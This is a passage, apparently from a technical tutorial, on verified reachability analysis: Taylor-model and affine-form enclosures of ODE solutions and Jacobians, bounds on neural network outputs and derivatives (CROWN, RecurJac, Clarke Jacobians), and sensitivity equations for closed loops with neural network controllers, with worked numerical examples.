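(∂y/∂θ₀)' = cos θ,  (∂y/∂a)' = t·cos θ.

The starting heading and the steering rate both lie in [−0.01, 0.01], so θ stays within ±0.015 for the half second studied. The method bounds each right-hand side over the whole period and multiplies by the elapsed time. This is quick, but the bounds are loose. For ∂y/∂a it gives [0, 0.25], while the true value at the end is t²/2 = 0.125, because the bound uses the largest value of t for the whole period. A Taylor expansion of order 2 or more would account for the growth of t.

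The published bound on ∂x/∂θ₀, ±0.00013, is too small, because the true derivative can reach about −0.006. The calculation uses the sine of 0.015 degrees, but the equations require radians. With radians, the same calculation gives ±0.0075. Correcting the error hardly changes the final result, moving the ends of the computed intervals for x by about 0.0001 at most, because the starting heading varies by only 0.01.

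### Three enclosures at once

The mean-value theorem needs the solution from one starting point and the range of the Jacobian over all of them. The variational equations contain f_x, which depends on the state, so bounding the Jacobian also requires an enclosure of the states from the whole starting set. The algorithm in Goubault and Putot's lecture slides therefore carries three enclosures from step to step:

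- the solution from the centre of the starting set,
- the solution from the whole starting set,
- the Jacobian over the whole starting set.

All three are polynomials in time with a bounded remainder, so the program can combine them at any moment within a step. The centre solution and the Jacobian give the inner approximation at that moment. At the end of the step, the program evaluates each enclosure and starts the next step from the results.

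As an example, suppose x' = −x² with x(0) in [0.9, 1.1], and we want to enclose the state x and its Jacobian J up to t = 0.5. The Jacobian satisfies the variational equation J' = −2xJ with J(0) = 1. The Taylor coefficients of orders one to three are −x², x³ and −x⁴ for the state, and −2xJ, 3x²J and −4x³J for the Jacobian.

With order 3 and steps of 0.1, the first a priori enclosure of the state is r = [0.779, 1.1]. It passes the test because r² is at most 1.21, so the state falls by at most 0.121. The state after one step lies in

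x − 0.1x² + 0.01x³ − 0.001·r⁴.

The polynomial part increases with x, so its values at 0.9 and 1.1 give its exact range, [0.8263, 0.9923]. Subtracting the remainder, which lies between 0.0003 and 0.0015, gives [0.8248, 0.9920]. A program that uses affine forms gets slightly wider bounds.

For the Jacobian, the a priori enclosure R = [0.78, 1] passes the test. After one step J lies in

1 − 0.2x + 0.03x² − 0.004·r³·R.

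The polynomial part covers [0.8163, 0.8443]. Subtracting the remainder term, which is between 0.0014 and 0.0054, gives [0.8109, 0.8429]. Later steps work the same way, except that the polynomial part is multiplied by the previous enclosure of J.

| Time | From the centre | From the whole set | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.9090, 0.9094] | [0.8248, 0.9920] | [0.8109, 0.8429] |
| 0.3 | [0.7690, 0.7697] | [0.7072, 0.8287] | [0.5638, 0.6222] |
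| 0.5 | [0.6665, 0.6671] | [0.6191, 0.7113] | [0.4145, 0.4781] |
| 0.5, exact | 0.6667 | [0.6207, 0.7097] | [0.4162, 0.4756] |

This equation has the exact solution x(t) = x₀/(1 + x₀t), whose derivative with respect to x₀ is 1/(1 + x₀t)². The last row of the table lists the exact sets of their values at t = 0.5, and each computed enclosure contains the corresponding set. The enclosure of the image is 3.4% wider than the exact set, and the enclosure of the Jacobian is 7% wider.

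The starting radius is 0.1, so the mean-value formulas give

- inner: [0.6671 − 0.04145, 0.6665 + 0.04145], or [0.6257, 0.7079] after rounding inwards,
- outer: [0.6665 − 0.04781, 0.6671 + 0.04781], or [0.6186, 0.7150] after rounding outwards.

Here the direct enclosure [0.6191, 0.7113] is tighter than the mean-value enclosure. Both contain the exact image, so a program can always intersect them.

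Computing the Jacobian can also require shorter steps than computing the reachable set alone. In this example, a single step of 0.5 passes the Picard test for the state with r = [0.295, 1.1], but no interval R passes it for the Jacobian. R would have to contain 1 − [0, 1]·r·R, and because r reaches 1.1, each attempt to include these values makes R wider still.

### Inputs that change over time

A constant input is an unknown number, and the formulas above cover it. If u varies, differentiating the equation along the solution also produces derivatives of u. For x' = −x + u, the second coefficient is

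F₂ = ½·(x − u + u'),

where the first two terms come from the change in x and the last from the change in u. In general, Goubault and Putot add one term for each derivative of u on which F_i depends:

F_(i+1) = (1/(i + 1))·(∂F_i/∂x · f + ∂F_i/∂u · u' + ∂F_i/∂u' · u'' + …).

The last coefficient of an order-k method contains derivatives of u up to order k − 1, so the program needs bounds on u and on each of these derivatives. If u is the wind, for example, an order-3 method needs bounds on the wind's strength, on how fast the wind can change, and on how fast that rate can change.

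If only the signal's strength is bounded, the program can still use order 1, but the result is looser. The state after a step then lies in x_j + h·f(r, U), however the signal varies during the step. Jumps in u are not a problem if they occur only at the ends of time steps, because u then has derivatives within each step. A controller that holds its output constant between samples meets this condition if the time grid includes the sampling times.

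This calculation encloses all signals within the given limits, so it is valid for outer approximations. For inner approximations, Goubault and Putot use only signals that are polynomials on each time step, as mentioned earlier:

u(t) = u₀ + u₁·(t − t_j) + u₂·(t − t_j)²/2 + …

The coefficients equal the value and the derivatives of the signal at the start of the step.

Each free coefficient adds a column to the Jacobian. The column is 0 until its time step begins. During the step, the column's derivative is f_x times the column plus an extra term, which is f_u times the corresponding power of t − t_j, divided by the same factorial as above. After the step, the derivative is just f_x times the column.

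For x' = −x + u over 2 seconds, suppose that u takes one constant value during the first second and another during the next. The columns at the end are 0.233 for the first value and 0.632 for the second. The first value has less influence because its effect has been decaying for a second. If u has the same value throughout, a single column, the sum 0.865, replaces the two. If u may also change linearly during the last second, its slope there adds a column of 0.368.

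The ranges of the coefficients depend on each other. In one version of the self-driving car example, the gains Kp and Kd vary over time, each staying within 0.05 of its centre and changing by at most 2 per second. A gain can therefore change by up to 0.04 in a step of 0.02 seconds. If a program allows any slope in [−2, 2], it must restrict the gain at the start of the step to within 0.01 of the centre. Otherwise, some combinations of starting value and slope would take the gain outside its allowed range, and the inner approximation could contain states that the car cannot reach.

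In this example, Goubault and Putot make Kp constant on each step and Kd linear. Over 5 seconds there are 250 steps, so Kp has 250 free coefficients and Kd has 500, and each coefficient has its own column. The gap between the inner and outer approximations is larger than with constant gains, partly because the outer approximation covers every signal within the limits while the inner one uses only a restricted family. Goubault and Putot expect the restricted signals to represent continuous ones well only as the time step approaches zero. Their robust inner approximation also guarantees robustness only against a Kd that is linear on each step.

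Treating a constant input as if it could vary over time adds input signals that cannot occur. The outer approximation stays valid but becomes looser, while the inner approximation may contain states the system cannot reach under any constant input.

### Delays

Measurements and commands often take time to arrive. The right-hand side then depends on an earlier state as well as the current one:

x'(t) = f(x(t), x(t − τ)).

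Here τ is the delay. Solving the equation requires the values of x over the whole interval of length τ before the start time, so a single state is no longer enough as the starting condition.

*Verified Integration of Differential Equations with Discrete Delay* describes the standard way to solve such equations, one slice of length τ at a time. In each slice, the delayed state x(t − τ) is already known from the previous slice, so the equation reduces to an ordinary differential equation. Its solution supplies the delayed state for the next slice. If the initial condition is uncertain, the set-based version replaces the known function from the previous slice with its Taylor enclosure.

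For example, let x'(t) = −x(t − 1), and let x equal a constant c in [0.9, 1.1] up to time 0. During the first second the derivative is −c, so x(t) = c·(1 − t), which reaches 0 at t = 1. During the next second the derivative is −c·(2 − t), which is still negative because it depends on the positive values of x from a second earlier, so x falls to −c/2. The reachable set at t = 2 is therefore [−0.55, −0.45]. Without the delay, x would stay positive and be about 0.135c at t = 2.

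The Jacobian also obeys a delay equation, with the usual term f_x·J(t) and a second term for the delayed state that contains the factor J(t − τ). In the example, J'(t) = −J(t − 1), with J = 1 up to time 0, so J(2) = −0.5. J(2) is the same for every c, so the mean-value theorem gives the exact reachable set.

In this example, the first derivative of x jumps from 0 to −c at time 0. Because of the delay, the second derivative jumps at t = 1 and the third at t = 2. A Taylor expansion must not extend across any of these points, so Goubault and Putot's tool divides the delay into a whole number of time steps, which places each jump at the end of a step.

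### Which errors accumulate

Errors in the outer enclosures carry over because each enclosure x_(j+1) is the starting set for the next step. In the example x' = −x², the enclosure of the image is 1.1% too wide at t = 0.1, 2.5% at t = 0.3 and 3.4% at t = 0.5. The excess grows slowly because the trajectories converge, which shrinks the earlier errors. If the trajectories diverge, the earlier errors grow. For x' = x, an initial excess of 0.001 becomes 0.148 after 5 seconds.

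The enclosure of the Jacobian carries over its own error from the previous step and gains more from the enclosure of the state, on which it depends through f_x. This is why it is relatively wider than the image in the example. In higher dimensions, the wrapping effect adds to both errors. Many Taylor methods limit this effect with Rudolf Lohner's technique of rotating the coordinates at each step, while Goubault and Putot use affine forms.

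Errors in the inner sets do not carry over, because the program computes each inner set anew from the outer enclosures. For example, in the rotating system x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ with only the starting value of x₁ uncertain, the derivative of x₁ with respect to that value is cos t. After a quarter turn the derivative is 0, and the inner set for x₁ shrinks to a point or becomes empty. After half a turn it is −1, and the inner set has almost its full width again.

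The inner approximation is still affected by the accumulated errors of the outer enclosures, since it depends on them at every moment. At t = 0.5 in the example x' = −x², the inner approximation is [0.6257, 0.7079], and the exact image is [0.6207, 0.7097]. Perfect enclosures of the centre solution and the Jacobian would improve the inner approximation only to [0.6251, 0.7082]. Most of the gap between the inner approximation and the exact image comes from the mean-value formula, which uses the smallest derivative everywhere. Over longer periods, errors in the enclosures can cause most of the gap.

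The program rounds outwards in all three enclosures. Only the final formula for the inner set needs inward rounding, so ordinary interval software can do almost all of the computation.

Shorter time steps reduce some errors but not all. In the first step of the example, the remainder term is uncertain by about ±0.00055. With steps of 0.05, this uncertainty falls to about a ninth, which more than makes up for the doubled number of steps. Affine forms cause a different error, because they replace the curved function x² by a line. For x in [0.9, 1.1], the new unknown in x² has the coefficient 0.005, which contributes 0.0005 to a step of length 0.1. Halving the step halves this contribution but doubles the number of steps, so the total stays about the same. Each step also gives the program another chance to merge unknowns. Goubault and Putot tried several time steps with RINO and found that the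 precision was fairly stable and did not always improve with shorter ones.

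## How are a neural network's outputs and derivatives bounded over a set?

The methods for discrete and continuous time need enclosures of a function and its partial derivatives over a set, and that function may contain a neural network. A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function σ to each component of the result. The components of Wx + b are called pre-activations. Common activation functions are tanh, the sigmoid sig(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and ReLU, which returns max(x, 0).

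### Passing an affine form through a layer

With affine forms, computing Wx + b is exact apart from rounding, so all the approximation error comes from the activation function. The program replaces the activation function with a line plus a new unknown, as it does for other smooth functions.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden tanh neurons and one output:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂,  y₂ = x₁ − x₂,  z = 2·tanh(y₁) − tanh(y₂),

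with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The inputs are 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ and 0.2 + 0.1ε₂, so

y₁ = 0.7 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂,  y₂ = 0.3 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂.

The pre-activation y₁ lies in [0.5, 0.9]. Over this range the chord of tanh has slope 0.635, and the function rises at most 0.0152 above it. Moving the chord up by half of that leaves an error of 0.0076. The same steps for y₂, which lies in [0.1, 0.5], give a slope of 0.906 and an error of 0.0053:

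tanh(y₁) = 0.5968 + 0.0635ε₁ + 0.0635ε₂ + 0.0076ε₃

tanh(y₂) = 0.2861 + 0.0906ε₁ − 0.0906ε₂ + 0.0053ε₄

z = 0.9074 + 0.0365ε₁ + 0.2177ε₂ + 0.0152ε₃ − 0.0053ε₄

The output therefore lies in [0.632, 1.183]. Interval arithmetic gives the wider interval [0.462, 1.333] because it bounds the two tanh terms separately, even though both grow with x₁ and partly cancel.

Goubault and Putot compute tanh as 2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1 and the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), instead of approximating tanh directly. The program then needs linear approximations only for the exponential and the reciprocal, which it already has for the rest of the system. However, approximating twice in a row increases the error. With the best line for each operation, the total error is 0.0191 for the first neuron and 0.0349 for the second, which is 2.5 and almost 7 times the error of direct linearisation. The output range widens to [0.574,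 1.239]. The difference matters less for narrower inputs.

### The Jacobian of a network

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with L layers, the last of which has no activation function, is

W_L · Σ_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · Σ₁ · W₁.

Each Σ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes σ' of one layer's neurons at their current pre-activations. The weights are fixed, so all the uncertainty comes from the slopes, as Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, point out. For the two smooth activation functions, the slopes follow from values that the program has already computed:

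tanh' = 1 − tanh²,  sig' = sig·(1 − sig).

Intervals for the slopes are also easy to find, because both functions are steepest at 0 and flatten on either side. The largest slope is at the pre-activation closest to 0, and the smallest is at the one farthest from it.

In the example, let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of the two neurons. The Jacobian's entries are 2s₁ − s₂ for x₁ and 2s₁ + s₂ for x₂. Intervals give s₁ in [0.486, 0.787] and s₂ in [0.786, 0.991], so the derivative with respect to x₁ lies in [−0.017, 0.787]. The lower end combines the slope at y₁ = 0.9 with the slope at y₂ = 0.1, but y₁ reaches 0.9 only at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, where y₂ is 0.3. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem for neuron values, where interval propagation allows combinations of values that are possible individually but not together. To address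 this, the paper propagates polytopes through the hidden layers.

Affine forms exclude some of these combinations. Squaring the forms for tanh(y₁) and tanh(y₂) gives

s₁ = 0.6348 − 0.0758ε₁ − 0.0758ε₂ − 0.0090ε₃ + 0.0091ε₅

s₂ = 0.9007 − 0.0519ε₁ + 0.0519ε₂ − 0.0030ε₄ + 0.0174ε₆

and the derivative with respect to x₁ then lies in [0.008, 0.729]. As a check, the last row of the table evaluates the network and its derivatives on an 11-by-11 grid over the input box.

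| Method | Output z | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.462, 1.333] | [−0.017, 0.787] | [1.760, 2.563] |
| Affine, tanh from exp and division | [0.574, 1.239] | [−0.051, 0.794] | [1.732, 2.577] |
| Affine, tanh linearised directly | [0.632, 1.183] | [0.008, 0.729] | [1.810, 2.531] |
| Smallest and largest grid values | 0.633 to 1.141 | 0.059 to 0.658 | 1.889 to 2.488 |

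All sampled values lie inside the enclosures. Only direct linearisation proves that the derivative with respect to x₁ is positive. With tanh built from exp and division, the affine bounds on the derivatives are even wider than the interval bounds.

If every entry of the Jacobian keeps its sign over the box, the function is monotone in each input and takes its extreme values at corners, so its output range can be computed exactly. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability* (2021) proves that this also holds for functions with kinks. Here both derivatives are positive, so evaluating the function at (0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3) gives the range [0.633, 1.141]. The mean-value formula does not require every derivative to keep its sign. With the centre value 0.917 and the affine lower bounds on the derivatives, it gives the inner approximation [0.736,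 1.099].

### Why the bounds loosen with depth and input width

The overestimation that the dependency problem causes in interval bounds grows from layer to layer (*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, 2026). Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, quantify this overestimation for small boxes. They multiply the absolute local derivatives along each path from an input to the output, then add the products over all paths. As the box shrinks, the overestimation factor approaches this sum divided by the sum of the absolute true derivatives.

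At the centre of the example, the sum over the paths is 4.37 and the true derivatives add up to 2.54, a ratio of 1.72. The interval range of z is in fact 1.71 times as wide as the exact range. Shrinking the input box does not lower this factor, but it does make the relative excess of affine forms go to zero.

A deeper network has more paths, and more of them cancel. If each layer rotates two values by 45 degrees and the neurons stay close to 0, where tanh is almost the identity, the wrapping effect makes the intervals about 32 times too wide after ten layers.

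The Jacobian bounds compound similarly, because each layer multiplies in another matrix of uncertain slopes. Even a ten-layer chain with one neuron per layer, weights of 1 and slopes in [0.8, 1] has a derivative anywhere between 0.107 and 1. General bounds that use only the size of the weights also grow quickly with depth. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) derives such a bound with one factor per layer. If each factor is 1.5, ten layers multiply the bound by about 58. An extra condition that limits the products of consecutive layers' factors removes this exponential growth.

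Wide input ranges make the slopes uncertain. If the two inputs in the example vary by 1 in each direction instead of 0.1, both slopes range over almost all of [0, 1], and the interval bound on the derivative with respect to x₁ becomes [−0.965, 1.961]. No method could prove this derivative positive on the whole box, because it is −0.86 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

### Linear bound propagation

An affine form uses the same slope for both sides of the enclosure, and the program chooses that slope before processing the later layers. Linear bound propagation, best known from the algorithm CROWN, bounds each activation function between two lines that may have different slopes. To bound the output from above, it works backwards through the layers, replacing each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This leaves a linear function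 of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. The lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

In the example, tanh lies above its chord and below its tangents. The upper bound on z = 2·tanh(y₁) − tanh(y₂) therefore uses a tangent for y₁ and the chord for y₂. A tangent at the midpoint 0.7 gives z ≤ 1.182, about as tight as the affine bound. A tangent at 0.9 gives z ≤ 1.152, closer to the true maximum of 1.141. A variant called α-CROWN numerically optimises choices such as the tangent point.

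The lines for a layer require bounds on its pre-activations. A CROWN analysis computes these bounds by treating the pre-activations as outputs and running the same backward pass. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that computes rough bounds with intervals and then tightens them with a series of such passes.

The slopes of the final linear bounds are not bounds on the Jacobian. With the tangent at 0.7, the upper bound on z has slope 0.363 in x₁ and the lower bound has slope 0.356, but the true derivative ranges from 0.059 to 0.658. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) accounts for this mismatch when bounding the error of a linearisation that uses the exact Jacobian at one point. It subtracts that linearisation from the CROWN bounds and takes the extremes of the difference over the box.

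The same technique can bound the derivative if we apply it to the formula for the Jacobian. In the example, this means placing each neuron's slope, 1 − tanh²(y), between two lines in y. Well-chosen lines give bounds of [0.058, 0.685] on the derivative with respect to x₁. The lower bound is close to the true minimum of 0.0587, while the affine computation gave 0.008. The affine bound is looser because it comes from squaring an approximation of tanh that already contains an error.

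### Products of several layers

The Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of the slopes of its activation functions. Additional hidden layers introduce products of uncertain quantities, and methods differ mainly in how they bound these products.

RecurJac works backwards from the output and uses the derivatives with known signs to avoid multiplying worst cases. Suppose the derivative is s·a − s·b, where s in [0.5, 1] is the slope of a neuron in a later layer, and a in [0.8, 1] and b in [0.2, 0.4] are slopes in an earlier one. Multiplying intervals gives [0.4, 1] − [0.1, 0.4] = [0, 0.9]. But s is positive, so the smallest value occurs at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, whatever s is. Fixing these two slopes leaves 0.4s, which is at least 0.2. In the same way, the largest value is at most 0.8, so the derivative lies in [0.2, 0.8].

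In a full network, fixing the slopes lets the algorithm merge two weight matrices into one. This leaves the same problem for a network with one fewer layer, which the algorithm solves recursively. Where the sign of a later derivative is unknown, the algorithm uses interval products instead.

Zhang and colleagues compared RecurJac with Fast-Lip, an earlier algorithm without the recursion, whose robustness bounds they describe as non-trivial only for networks with fewer than four layers. RecurJac's bounds were up to two orders of magnitude smaller. On their largest network, which had ten layers of up to 2,048 neurons, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one CPU core and Fast-Lip took 2.4. A version of RecurJac that starts from the first layer sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but it took hours because its running time grows with the number of inputs and images have thousands, which would not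 be a problem for a controller with only a few inputs.

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that RecurJac is a special case of linear bound propagation. They write the computation of the Jacobian as a second network attached to the original one, and propagate linear bounds through both. For ReLU, a neuron's slope can be anything in [0, 1] if its pre-activation can have either sign. If a later derivative D lies in [−1.5, 1.5], for example, RecurJac bounds the product of D and this slope by the same interval, while Shi and colleagues bound it between the lines 0.5D − 0.75 and 0.5D + 0.75. Their bounds are 1.5 apart instead of 3, and they prove that no other pair of lines is tighter.

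The program also uses branch and bound. It picks a ReLU neuron whose input has an uncertain sign, splits the problem into one case where the neuron's slope is 0 and another where it is 1, and bounds each case separately.

The experiments measure the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs in a region. For a smooth network, it is the largest norm of the Jacobian over that region. The simplest bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. The table shows averages over 100 images, and the results use branch and bound only where stated.

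| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 (397 with branch and bound) |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 (5,459 with branch and bound) |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

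The advantage grows with the size of the network, although a bound of a million is still too large to be very useful. On a network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, closer to the size of a typical benchmark controller, the exact constant is 12.13. Shi and colleagues' method gave a bound of 12.28 without splitting, RecurJac gave 12.38, and the product of norms gave 24.31. A good relaxation therefore already gives nearly exact bounds for small controllers, at least over small input regions.

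Smooth activation functions need a different treatment of the products, because the slopes vary continuously. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, place each layer's Jacobian between linear functions of the pre-activations and multiply these with McCormick's inequalities. If a ≥ 0.5 and b ≥ 0.2, for instance, then (a − 0.5)(b − 0.2) cannot be negative, so

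a·b ≥ 0.2a + 0.5b − 0.1.

The right-hand side is linear again, so the bounds can be carried through to the next layer. Upper bounds on a and b give a second inequality of this kind, and Vertovec and colleagues use the average of the two.

The gradients are needed to verify barrier functions, which are networks whose sign separates a safe region from the rest of the state space. For a tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, this method took 1.7 seconds to complete the proof, while dReal, a solver that reasons about the exact nonlinear formulas, took 635 seconds. For a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the method took 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The method succeeds partly because it splits the state space where the bounds are inconclusive. The hardest example required three million regions and 36 minutes.

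Such bounds have since become a standard feature. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how the verifier automatically appends the gradient computation to the network and bounds the result like any other output. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, also combine automatic differentiation with CROWN, and show that the way the formula containing the Jacobian is written affects how tight the bounds are. In a one-dimensional example, they bound a quantity that must never be positive. The usual form gives [−5.75, 1.5], while an algebraically equal form with fewer repeated variables gives [−5, 0], which proves the property.

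### What a Lipschitz constant leaves out

The exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, so a separate line of research focuses on bounding it. LipSDP, a method from 2019, expresses the limits on every neuron's slope as one large matrix inequality and solves a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, contrasts the product of norms, which is quick to compute but loose, with exact mixed-integer methods, which work only for small networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the method of Shi and colleagues as nearly as tight as the exact methods and able to handle larger models.

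Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, make the semidefinite approach local by computing a separate slope range for each neuron from the given input region. They make it faster by splitting the large matrix inequality into one small problem per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. When the region is small, their bound is close to the norm of the Jacobian at its centre.

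In the example network, the product of the norms is √10, about 3.16. The gradient has this length at the origin, where both slopes are 1, so no smaller global bound is possible. Over the small input box, the gradient's length is at most 2.57. Using the largest slopes in the box, 0.787 and 0.991, lowers the bound to 2.63.

A Lipschitz constant is enough for an outer approximation because it limits how far the output can move from its centre value. The inner approximation also requires lower bounds on the derivatives and their signs, which methods that bound each entry of the Jacobian from both sides can provide. Shi and colleagues used such bounds to check whether a network that predicts high income responds monotonically to individual features. They proved that the predicted confidence increases with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, compared with 95 for RecurJac.

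### ReLU networks and the Clarke Jacobian

The slope of ReLU, max(x, 0), jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so the ordinary mean-value theorem does not apply. For example, ReLU rises by 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, so its average slope there is 0.5, but its derivative never equals 0.5.

Frank Clarke's generalised Jacobian extends the derivative to kinks, where it contains the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of these limits. For ReLU, it is {0} for negative x, {1} for positive x and the interval [0, 1] at 0. With this Jacobian in place of the derivative, a version of the mean-value theorem due to Gérard Lebourg holds for every function with a finite Lipschitz constant. An enclosure of the Clarke Jacobian over a box can therefore replace the derivative bounds in the outer mean-value formula.

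ReLU causes no error if no pre-activation changes sign over the box. Replacing tanh with ReLU in the example network makes z equal to x₁ + 3x₂ on the original box, because both pre-activations are positive there. Affine forms reproduce this function exactly.

The inner formula for a single output also remains valid, because a function whose Clarke derivative is at least m > 0 still rises by at least m per unit. In practice, however, m is often 0. For example, if the range of x₂ changes to [−0.6, −0.4], y₁ lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and its slope in [0, 1]. The derivative with respect to x₁ then lies in 2·[0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 1], which contains 0, so x₁ adds nothing to the inner approximation. The derivative with respect to x₂ lies in [1, 3]. With a centre value of −1, the formulas give an inner approximation of [−1.1, −0.9] and an outer approximation of [−1.4, −0.6]. The exact range is [−1.2, −0.6].

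An uncertain neuron can be less harmful than this. For x₂ in [0.4, 0.6], only the sign of y₂ is uncertain, and y₂ has the smaller weight. The derivatives lie in [1, 2] and [2, 3], so both inputs still contribute. The inner approximation is [1.7, 2.3], and the exact range is [1.6, 2.4].

Smaller boxes tighten the derivative bounds less for ReLU than for tanh, whose slope intervals shrink with the box. The ReLU slope interval stays [0, 1] on any box, however small, where the pre-activation takes both signs, so removing the uncertainty requires splitting the inputs along the kink, where the pre-activation is zero.

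*A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) computes enclosures of the Clarke Jacobian for programs that combine ReLU, maxima, minima and some branches with ordinary arithmetic. Its tool, DeepJ, runs forward-mode automatic differentiation with intervals. If the value interval of a maximum or minimum includes a kink, the derivative interval must cover the derivatives on both sides of the kink.

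They illustrate this with a two-pixel image whose contrast changes by α in [0, 0.1]. For the brighter pixel, the tool bounds the value by [0.9, 1.05] and the derivative by [0.4, 0.62]. The program then caps pixel values at 1, their maximum, and a capped value has a derivative of 0. The bounds therefore become [0.9, 1] for the value and [0, 0.62] for the derivative.

The two pixels then pass through a small tanh network. The tool bounds the derivative of the network's second output with respect to α by [−0.84, 0.012]. Differentiating the formulas by hand shows that this derivative lies between about −0.43 and −0.31. The output therefore always decreases as α grows, but the tool's interval doesn't prove this because its upper bound is slightly above zero.

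Storing a separate interval for each entry of the Jacobian also discards relations between the entries. In the ReLU example with x₂ in [−0.6, −0.4], the Clarke derivatives are 2s − 1 and 2s + 1 for the same slope s, so they always differ by 2. The enclosure [−1, 1] × [1, 3] contains the pair (−1, 3), which never occurs.

Intervals are simple, so the analysis is fast. On a convolutional network with more than 62,000 neurons, DeepJ processed 100 images in a median time of 15 seconds for changes in contrast or haze, and in under 1.4 minutes for rotations. A version that also accounts for floating-point rounding took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long. Each of these perturbations has a single parameter, so one forward pass is enough.

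Richer representations can recover much of the lost precision. The 2023 method of Laurel and colleagues bounds each chain, product or quotient rule as a whole. On their largest convolutional network, it produced local Lipschitz bounds up to 2,750 times as tight as those from an earlier zonotope analysis.

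## What changes when the network is the controller?

When a neural network controls a physical system, called the plant, the network's input is a state that its own earlier commands helped produce. The computation therefore has to preserve the link between each state and its command, in addition to bounding the network's output. The equations for the Jacobian of the flow also gain a term for how the network's output changes with the state.

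### The sampled loop

A digital controller acts at fixed times. At each sampling time τ_k = kT, the network h reads the state, and the actuators hold its output until the next sampling time. T is the control step. During that step the plant obeys

x'(t) = f(x(t), h(x(τ_k)), w(t)) for τ_k ≤ t < τ_(k+1).

The network's inputs are often measurements y(x), such as a distance, instead of the full state. In that case, h is the network applied to y(x). *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* also pairs a continuous-time plant with a discrete-time neural controller.

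The command jumps at each sampling time τ_k, so a Taylor step has to end there. The program also needs an enclosure of the state at exactly that time to pass through the network. The time grid must therefore contain every τ_k, but it can contain other points. For benchmarks with control steps of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, Goubault and Putot use Taylor steps of 0.05 seconds, so each control step contains two or four of them. Shorter Taylor steps do not add network analyses, because the program analyzes the network only at the sampling times.

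Holding the command also simplifies the Taylor coefficients. The command is an unknown constant within a control step, so computing the coefficients requires higher derivatives of f but not of h. It would require both if the network acted continuously.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) implement the hold by adding the command u to the state, with u' = 0. At each sampling time, their algorithm encloses the network's output and then follows the enlarged system to the next sampling time.

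### The closed-loop sensitivity equations

Let J(t) be the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the starting state x₀. To find its equation, differentiate the loop equation with respect to x₀. Two arguments of f depend on x₀. The current state contributes f_x·J(t), as it does without a controller. The command is h(x(τ_k)), whose derivative is Dh(x(τ_k))·J(τ_k) by the chain rule, where Dh is the network's Jacobian. Together they give

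J'(t) = f_x·J(t) + f_u·Dh(x(τ_k))·J(τ_k).

The last term is easiest to follow from right to left. J(τ_k) measures how much a small change in the starting state changes the state the network reads. Dh converts this into a change in the command, and f_u converts that into a change in x'. The factor is J(τ_k) rather than J(t) because the network does not read the state again until the next sampling time. J is continuous at the sampling times, but its slope jumps there.

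For a constant disturbance w, the column W of the Jacobian has an extra term:

W'(t) = f_x·W(t) + f_u·Dh(x(τ_k))·W(τ_k) + f_w,  W(0) = 0.

Since W is 0 at the first sampling time, the network does not respond to the disturbance until the second. The same rule applies to a freely chosen input, with the derivative of f with respect to that input in place of f_w.

These equations also give a formula for a whole control step. Let A be the derivative of x(τ_(k+1)) with respect to x(τ_k) for a fixed command, and B its derivative with respect to the command. Both come from the variational equations without a controller. Then

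J(τ_(k+1)) = (A + B·Dh(x(τ_k)))·J(τ_k).

For x' = ax + u, these are the derivatives found earlier, e^(aT) and (e^(aT) − 1)/a.

In discrete time, f_x and f_u take the place of A and B:

∂x(k+1)/∂x(0) = (f_x + f_u·Dh(x(k)))·∂x(k)/∂x(0).

The Mountain Car benchmark has two state variables, the position x₁ and the velocity x₂:

x₁(k+1) = x₁ + x₂,  x₂(k+1) = x₂ + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3x₁).

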